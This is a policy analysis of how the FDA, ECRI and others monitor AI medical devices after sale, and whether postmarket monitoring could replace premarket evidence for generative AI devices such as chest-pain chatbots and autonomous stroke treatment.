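A registry collects results from many hospitals, so it can combine what hospitals know about outcomes with the manufacturer's ability to compare sites. Radiology is the obvious field to start in, because most authorized devices are there and most scans already have a written report. The American College of Radiology has a registry called Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports and lets departments compare their figures with those of others. It measures agreement with the radiologist, which is not always the same as accuracy.

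The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes that health systems pool their performance data in registries that protect patients' privacy and manufacturers' intellectual property, and that manufacturers regularly retest their devices on existing data. The requirements would apply only to devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, which would keep the cost down. If a device relies on another company's language model, retesting could reveal that an update had changed its answers. Retesting would not detect drift in a locked model, so detecting it would depend on the registry.

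In August 2026, ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices since 1972, to cover errors and near misses that involve AI. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard. Staff can report problems with any AI tool used in care, including chatbots and programs that write clinical notes, many of which the FDA does not regulate as devices. Schabacker said in November that reports had begun to arrive.

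The investigation is an improvement on MAUDE, where the FDA and researchers often have to take a report at face value. But the network still depends on someone noticing an error and reporting it. ECRI's survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, shows how uncertain that is. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small, and the respondents probably too interested in safety, for the survey to show how common errors are. The large share who were unsure is more informative, because hospitals would expect these people to know.

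### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in actual use. Schabacker had described the project at a conference on November 18, saying that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help it develop a framework for measuring device performance over time in clinical settings. According to Health Data Management, he did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

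The most detailed account of the scope is a post on a physician's blog, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). According to the post, ECRI will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group of hospitals, analyze 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

| Part of the project | Status in early December 2026 |
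|---|---|
| Contract with the FDA | Awarded |
| Advisory group of hospitals | Recruiting until March 2027 |
| Framework for measuring performance | Promised |
| Analysis of 12 months of data | Promised |
| Public dashboards and evaluation reports | Promised |

The known facts fit Schabacker's description of the project better than Yesil's more ambitious one, which is of a nationwide surveillance system that will work in real time. If ECRI starts to collect data only when recruitment ends, it will not have a full year of results before the spring of 2028. The hospitals that volunteer may also be the larger ones that already test their models, in which case ECRI would learn little about rural hospitals.

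The project's value depends on choices ECRI has not yet announced, above all whether the hospitals will supply confirmed diagnoses or only counts of alerts and software failures. If ECRI gets the diagnoses and publishes results for each named product and version, hospitals will be able for the first time to compare a manufacturer's claims with independent results from many sites.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

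None of these systems fully covers the models that hospitals develop. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that in 2024, 80% of hospitals used predictive models from their records vendor and 50% used models they had built. These must be shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI, since only 71% of all hospitals do. That would mean about 35% of US hospitals run at least one model they built.

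A hospital that builds its own model can monitor it more easily in some ways. It already has the code, the inputs and the patients' outcomes, so it doesn't have to negotiate for data, and its developers can ask nurses why they ignore an alert. However, the people who check the model may be the ones who built it, and they have no other sites for comparison. Hospitals generally use such models without FDA review, so the studies of MAUDE and recalls don't cover them. A hospital could replace a failed sepsis model without anyone outside learning of the failure.

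RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a 2026 proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute. He wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use, which would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

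The middle course, between requiring FDA submissions for hospital-built models and leaving them unregulated, is appealing. A company can recover the cost of an FDA application from hundreds of customers, but a hospital that built a model for its own wards cannot. If the hospital had to file a new submission for every significant change, it might keep using an outdated model or stop developing it. Leaving these models unregulated is also hard to defend, because a wrong prediction from a hospital's own software can delay treatment as badly as one from a company's.

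That last point can also be used against the proposal. If an academic hospital could run a sepsis model without the monitoring that the FDA requires of Bayesian Health, its patients would have less protection from the same kind of error. The framework would have to require at least as much monitoring, even if it dropped the premarket submission.

It would also be difficult to decide which models qualify. A university may own 20 hospitals with very different patients, so a model developed at one can face the same problems at the others as a commercial product would. A start-up could develop its software with an academic partner, use it there for years under the lighter rules, and then present that record as evidence when it applies to the FDA. This might produce better evidence than many devices have now, or it might let a company test an unproven product on patients with little oversight.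 The outcome would depend on the rules about who may profit from the model and how widely it may be used.

A framework limited to academic medical centers would also leave out many hospitals that build their own models. Those hospitals probably have fewer specialists to check the results, so they arguably need outside oversight more. Congress could include them and let them share testing staff with a larger center, but new legislation may take years. In the meantime, the FDA could issue guidance on how far the exemption for licensed practitioners extends to hospital networks, so that hospitals would at least know which of their models the agency already considers subject to its rules.

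## Whether postmarket monitoring can replace premarket evidence

Adverse event reports and recalls reveal little about gradual declines in performance, and ECRI's monitoring project has no results yet. Even so, the FDA is considering whether monitoring could replace some premarket testing. In a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the agency asked whether to authorize some generative AI devices with less certainty about their benefits and risks, in return for closer monitoring after sale.

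### Why generative AI makes the question harder

The FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce new content, such as text, images or audio (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

A program that detects bleeding on head CT scans receives one kind of image and gives one of two answers, so a few hundred scans are enough to roughly estimate its accuracy. A chatbot that advises patients with chest pain has to respond to whatever they type. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰), and patients can describe each combination in many different words.

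The chatbot's answers to the same question also vary. If it gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in 50, a tester who asks once has a 98% chance of getting an acceptable answer. Asking 100 times gives an 87% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, but someone then has to grade 100 answers to a single question.

Many of these devices will also depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies. The CT program changes only when its manufacturer releases a new version, but the chatbot could change overnight if the supplier updates its model. The manufacturer can also change the chatbot's behavior without retraining, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or the filters that block unsafe answers.

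Regulators have almost no experience with devices that use generative AI. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any, and MedTech Dive reported after August that none on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model conducts the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content and a clinician supervises.

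### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA first proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts. It runs from general information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, through advice that directs the user to do something, to actions that a clinician supervises and finally to autonomous actions. The other axis measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. These are some of the FDA's examples, according to Innolitics:

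| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the user to act | Recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts without supervision | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not lower the advice's position on the grid. The FDA would also consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. It would count too much caution as an error, as well as too little, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would not qualify as safe.

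Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid calls for or how the grid relates to the three device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that a small change in how the FDA describes a device could greatly change what its maker has to do, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks.

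For premarket evaluation, the FDA borrows from how doctors train and qualify. The manufacturer would first run the finished device, not just the foundation model, through large sets of standardized tests. Innolitics lists ten elements the tests could cover, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's purpose when a user pushes for something else, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. Software that acts by itself would also have to pause for human approval before an irreversible step. The second stage is clinical confirmation in real or realistic conditions.

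The Chamber objects to calling this a test of "competency" and prefers to test the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. The distinction matters because a medical licensing exam covers only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners can assume that someone who passes also has ordinary human abilities that the exam leaves out. That assumption isn't safe for software, which might calculate every dose correctly and still miss an obvious sign of distress.

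After sale, the FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring:

- In periodic re-benchmarking, the manufacturer repeats the standardized tests and compares the results with the premarket thresholds.
- Independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer watches for drift and other declines in performance.

The agency also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do part of this work. According to MedTech Dive, the manufacturer would be responsible for monitoring, though others might help.

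The FDA proposes a voluntary master file to help manufacturers that build on another company's model. The supplier would give the FDA a confidential file with contents such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove that their own products are safe and effective. However, suppliers have little reason to take part, and the FDA asks what would make the file useful despite this.

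None of this is policy or even draft guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for these approaches. Lenz thinks the premarket suggestions fit within existing processes but the postmarket ones may need new authority. Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later.

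### The argument for the trade

Innolitics has argued since 2024 for exchanging premarket evidence for monitoring, and considers this the most important idea in the paper. A premarket study covers one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch. The company has to pay for it before it has any revenue, and the cost can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device, and sales can pay for it. Innolitics sells its services to companies seeking authorization, so it would gain from a cheaper route to market, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits. It rests on four premises:

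1. Premarket tests cannot cover how people will really use the device.
2. Monitoring would reveal the failures that those tests miss.
3. It would reveal them before they harmed many patients.
4. The manufacturer or the FDA would then correct the device or withdraw it.

All four have to be true. If nobody acts on the results, for example, monitoring only produces a better record of the harm.

### What premarket tests leave out

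Premarket tests cannot reveal every risk, and rare errors are especially hard to rule out. If a chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 3,000 test conversations, its manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no dangerous advice. Premarket tests also cannot show how doctors' habits will change after a year of using the device.

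But an incomplete test can still prevent a lot of harm. The silent trial in Toronto exposed the kidney model's failure before any child's care depended on it. Monitoring after launch would have revealed the same fault, but only once doctors were seeing the model's results. The premise therefore supports adding monitoring much more strongly than it supports dropping tests.

Supporters of trading premarket evidence for postmarket monitoring can reply that monitoring need not replace the most informative tests. Standardized tests are cheap to repeat once written, and silent deployment puts nobody at risk. The FDA could require both and give up only the most expensive evidence, such as the step from 3,000 conversations to 30,000. This version of the trade is far more plausible than replacing premarket testing in general.

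### Whether monitoring would reveal the failures

Suppose the chest pain chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000, or 100 a month. If clinicians review 500 randomly chosen conversations a month, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the dangerous ones in a given month. On average they will need two months to find the first, and by then the chatbot will have given dangerous advice about 200 times.

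A supervisory AI could make the search much more efficient. If it flags 80% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the others, clinicians will read 1,079 conversations each month, 80 of which contain dangerous advice. They will do about twice the work and find 160 times as many errors. Innolitics proposes something similar for grading. Under its proposal, experts label a thousand cases, a language model learns from these to judge the rest, and people audit a sample of its judgments.

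The weakness of this method is that the supervisor may make the same mistakes as the device, particularly if both use the same foundation model. If neither recognizes jaw pain as a possible sign of a heart attack, the supervisor will approve the chatbot's bad advice. Under its premarket proposals, the FDA would expect any judge of a device's answers, human or AI, to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer. Independence reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies can have similar gaps. Clinicians should therefore continue to review a random sample of conversations.

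Reading conversations also reveals only the errors that show in the text. A reviewer can see that the chatbot ignored a description of crushing chest pain, but not that a patient who reported mild indigestion, and got reasonable advice to stay home, had a heart attack that night. To find these cases, the manufacturer needs data on patients' outcomes, perhaps from hospital records or from calls to a random sample of patients a week later. Some patients will not answer, and those who died or were hospitalized are probably among the hardest to reach.

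### When a supplier changes the model

Re-benchmarking is better at detecting the effects of changes that a supplier makes. The patients in a standardized test stay the same, so a clear drop in the score suggests that the device is the cause. If the chatbot recognized 950 of 1,000 simulated emergencies before sale and 920 after the supplier updated its model, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance.

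In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change to a cloud supplier's model. With 100,000 conversations a month, a change that caused dangerous advice in an extra 1 of every 1,000 would affect about three patients before the next nightly test, compared with 100 before the next monthly test. Either test would catch the change only if it included the kind of patient for whom the new model fails.

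Test questions can also become unreliable through contamination, which the FDA warns about. This happens when public test questions end up in a model's training data, so a new version scores well because it was trained on the answers. A manufacturer can keep its questions private, but if it runs them on the supplier's servers every night, it needs a contract that forbids the supplier from training on them.

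Contracts could prevent many of these problems. A manufacturer can require advance notice of changes and the right to keep using a fixed version until it has tested the next one. It can then plan for each change, and a predetermined change control plan might cover it. However, a small company may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and the supplier may eventually retire the old version. The manufacturer must then have a tested replacement ready or stop offering the device.

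The FDA has not decided how much control it wants over such changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Lenz identifies a gap in the current quality rules. After a device is released, a design change triggers new verification, but nothing clearly requires the manufacturer to verify the device again if its performance drifts without a distinct change.

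### How many patients would be harmed first

The third premise depends on a product of four quantities:

expected harm = patients per month × rate of dangerous errors × chance that an error harms the patient × months until correction

If 1 in 10 patients who get dangerous advice from the chatbot comes to harm, and the manufacturer takes three months to find and correct the fault, the expected number of patients harmed is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 3 = 30. If the chatbot suggests skin creams, the harm might be an extra week of itching, but if it advises on chest pain, some of the 30 could die.

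Phased deployment is the best answer to this objection. Suppose the manufacturer is limited to 5,000 conversations a month at first, and clinicians still review 500 of them. The reviewers will find a dangerous error as quickly as before, because they read the same number of conversations, but the expected harm falls from 30 patients to one or two. If they read 3,000 conversations over six months and find no dangerous advice, the manufacturer will have a reasonable case for expanding. But a small release brings in little revenue, which weakens the argument that sales will pay for the monitoring.

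Delaying deployment can also harm patients. If the chatbot would send people to the hospital sooner than a busy telephone line does, some patients will get there later than they could have during each month of further study. But the chatbot's accuracy is still uncertain, so it may not be better than the telephone line. The argument against delay is strongest for a device that has already done well in silent deployment and would serve people who otherwise get no advice.

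### Whether anyone would act

The FDA has made similar trades before. When it approves a high-risk device, it can require further studies as a condition of approval, and it can order surveillance of devices already on sale. A 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined both kinds of study. The FDA had required 313 studies as conditions of approval since 2007. Manufacturers had completed about a fifth and were still working on most of the others, and slow patient enrollment was a common cause of delay. Of the 392 surveillance studies ordered since 2008, nearly nine in ten had become inactive. A study could become inactive because the manufacturer stopped selling the device or combined several orders into one study, so not all of these were failures, but the FDA often waited years for results.

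Accelerated approval of drugs is a closer parallel. Under this program the FDA approves a drug for a serious disease because it improves an indirect measure, such as the size of a tumor, and requires a later trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals for more than five years:

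| Status after more than five years | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Confirmatory trial still unfinished | 7 (15%) |

Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better, so the FDA converted some approvals without such proof. Withdrawal can also be slow when a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. By then, Congress had changed the law to let the FDA withdraw drugs more quickly and require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

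These records are discouraging, but AI differs from drugs and implants in how manufacturers can collect data and withdraw a product. Software can record every output automatically, while a drug company has to recruit patients, many of whom won't join a trial if they can already get the drug. Many of the surveillance orders concerned implants such as hip joints, which can take years to fail and need surgery to remove, whereas a manufacturer can switch off a chatbot in minutes.

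Other differences between accelerated drug approval and chatbot deployment favor caution. A confirmatory trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who do not, so it can measure benefit. Re-benchmarking a chatbot and reviewing its conversations involve no such comparison. A drug also stays the same while its trial runs, whereas a supplier may have replaced the model behind a chatbot before the monitoring results arrive. Finally, accelerated approval is reserved for serious diseases, for which patients may reasonably accept more uncertainty than someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

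In all of these programs, manufacturers have less incentive to produce evidence after authorization than before it. A company cannot sell its product until it produces the evidence required for authorization, but afterwards it earns money whether or not the remaining evidence arrives, and a bad result can only hurt sales. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 authorized AI devices to a registered prospective trial, which fits this pattern.

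The FDA seems aware of the problem. Lenz recalls that its earlier guidance on benefits and risks already allowed postmarket data to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use the data this way. Its 2026 rule on skin lesion software is a cautious example of this approach and normally requires evidence both before and after sale.

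A binding rule could make action more likely. For a new type of device, the FDA could write a special control that sets the number of cases to review and the error rate at which a clinician must again approve every output. A stronger rule would make the authorization expire after two years unless the manufacturer had submitted good results, so a company that collected no evidence would lose its authorization. Congress would probably have to create this kind of authorization.

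### What companies, clinicians and patients have asked for

The debate goes back at least to November 2024, when the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting, on managing generative AI devices throughout their life cycle. Its recommendations covered both premarket evidence and performance after sale. At the public hearing, Innolitics proposed trading premarket evidence for postmarket monitoring. Afterwards, according to RAPS, AdvaMed told the FDA that its existing premarket and postmarket powers were sufficient and asked it to avoid duplicate requirements. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the agency to update its routes to market for the new technology.

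The industry's best argument against new monitoring rules is that companies already have to control their designs and investigate faults. In comments on the FDA's 2025 request about monitoring, AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm patient safety and innovation, as MedTech Dive reported. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* also describes industry's preference for the existing quality-system rules. A single rule for every product would indeed waste effort on devices that users can easily check.

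This position is hard to reconcile with the trade, however, because the FDA cannot safely accept less premarket evidence in return for monitoring that it has no power to enforce. AdvaMed could reply that it was objecting to new duties on top of the present premarket standards, and that it would view them differently if those standards were lowered in exchange. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also asked the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates, but conceded that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI tools in healthcare, or how. If that is still true, the second premise depends on methods that the industry has yet to agree on.

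In its comments of October 19, 2026, the Chamber emphasizes the harm of getting the balance wrong in either direction. Rules that are too strict keep useful tools from patients, especially where care is scarce. The Chamber wants testing and postmarket controls to increase gradually with risk, and asks the FDA for examples of when silent deployment would provide enough evidence to support a review. Silent deployment could offer a middle way, since it tests the device on real patients without exposing them to its mistakes.

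Doctors and hospitals worry more about who would do the monitoring. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Provider groups have lobbied the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In its comments on the 2025 request, the American Hospital Association wanted oversight after deployment to focus on higher-risk devices and warned that rural and safety-net hospitals lack resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. If the FDA lowered the premarket standard and manufacturers then relied on hospitals to find errors, costs would shift to the institutions least able to pay them.

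Patients who responded to the same request wanted stronger reporting, according to MedTech Dive. They have a particular reason to, because a patient who uses an authorized device during its monitoring period may not know that important questions about it remain open. A participant in a premarket study, by contrast, agrees to take a risk with a review board's oversight and can leave. The FDA could partly address this difference by requiring manufacturers to disclose, on the device's label and in the chatbot itself, which claims are still unconfirmed.

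Academic researchers provide both the model for the FDA's approach and some of the best evidence against relying on it too heavily. The agency cites a proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel to license clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors. The comparison supports a gradual approach, because new doctors practice under supervision before they practice alone. Abulibdeh and colleagues, however, propose trials after clearance that would add to premarket evidence, not replace it.

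The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters gave competing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, providers and device companies. At a Boston conference on October 20, the day after the comment period closed, FDA and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

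Jessica Paulsen, now the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, spoke at the conference. In *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a government release from the day before, she called for a proportionate approach based on the life cycle and for close work with the FDA. That month the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, including continuous monitoring after deployment, according to pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026). A regulator can adopt continuous monitoring without lowering its premarket standards, so the British decision does not endorse accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring.

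### How far the trade could go for two devices

The first hypothetical device drafts advice for patients who send in descriptions of poison ivy and similar rashes. A nurse reads each draft and approves or corrects it before the patient sees it. The second examines patients with a suspected stroke and, without asking a doctor, starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug. The drug can prevent disability if a clot caused the stroke, but it can kill a patient who is already bleeding.

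| | Rash advice, with a nurse's approval | Autonomous stroke treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before sale | Standardized tests, including dangerous rashes, and a short silent deployment | Standardized tests, a long silent deployment, supervised use and a prospective study |
| Could wait until after sale | Precise error rates, results for less common rashes | Results in rare groups, whom the device refers to a doctor in the meantime |
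| Monitoring | Nurses' corrections and a random sample of approved advice | Expert review of every treatment |
| Response to a bad result | Correct the device while nurses continue to check | Require a doctor's approval for every order at once |

Suppose the rash program handles 10,000 messages a month and 2% of its drafts are wrong. Nurses correct 150 of the 200 wrong drafts, and 50 reach patients, most of whom itch for a few days longer. The manufacturer learns of the 150 corrections with almost no extra work. To find errors the nurses miss, independent clinicians review 400 of the 9,850 drafts that nurses approved unchanged, and they should find about two errors each month. A large premarket study would add little in this case.

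Rashes that signal a dangerous infection are the exception. The manufacturer should show before sale that even a supervised program recognizes them. If the program identifies all of 300 varied test cases, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such cases, provided that the test cases resemble real ones. The test takes days and requires no patients, so there is no reason to leave it until after sale.

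The calculation for the stroke device is very different. Suppose 6% of correctly treated patients have a serious bleed in the brain, and the way the device selects patients raises this to 8%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the increase, monitoring needs data on about 960 treated patients. About 77 of them will have a serious bleed instead of the expected 58, so about 19 people will have been harmed before the evidence is adequate. Selling to more hospitals would shorten the wait but would not reduce that number. At 1,000 treatments a month, each further month that the manufacturer or the FDA takes to respond adds 20 serious bleeds.

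Silent deployment could supply better evidence without causing any of these bleeds. Suppose the increase arises because 4% of the patients the device selects should not get the drug, and half of those bleed because of it. Experts who review 1,000 of its selections will find about 40 unsuitable patients, which is a clearer signal than 19 extra bleeds among 58 expected ones. The manufacturer could then let the device propose orders for a doctor to approve, and seek authorization for autonomous use only after a prospective study.

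Supporters of trading premarket evidence for postmarket monitoring might object that some hospitals have no stroke specialist at night, and that patients there lose brain tissue during the wait for more evidence. This is a good reason to run the prospective study at those hospitals first, with a remote specialist who can stop an order. Their patients have the most to gain from the device, and the study can compare it with the care they actually receive.
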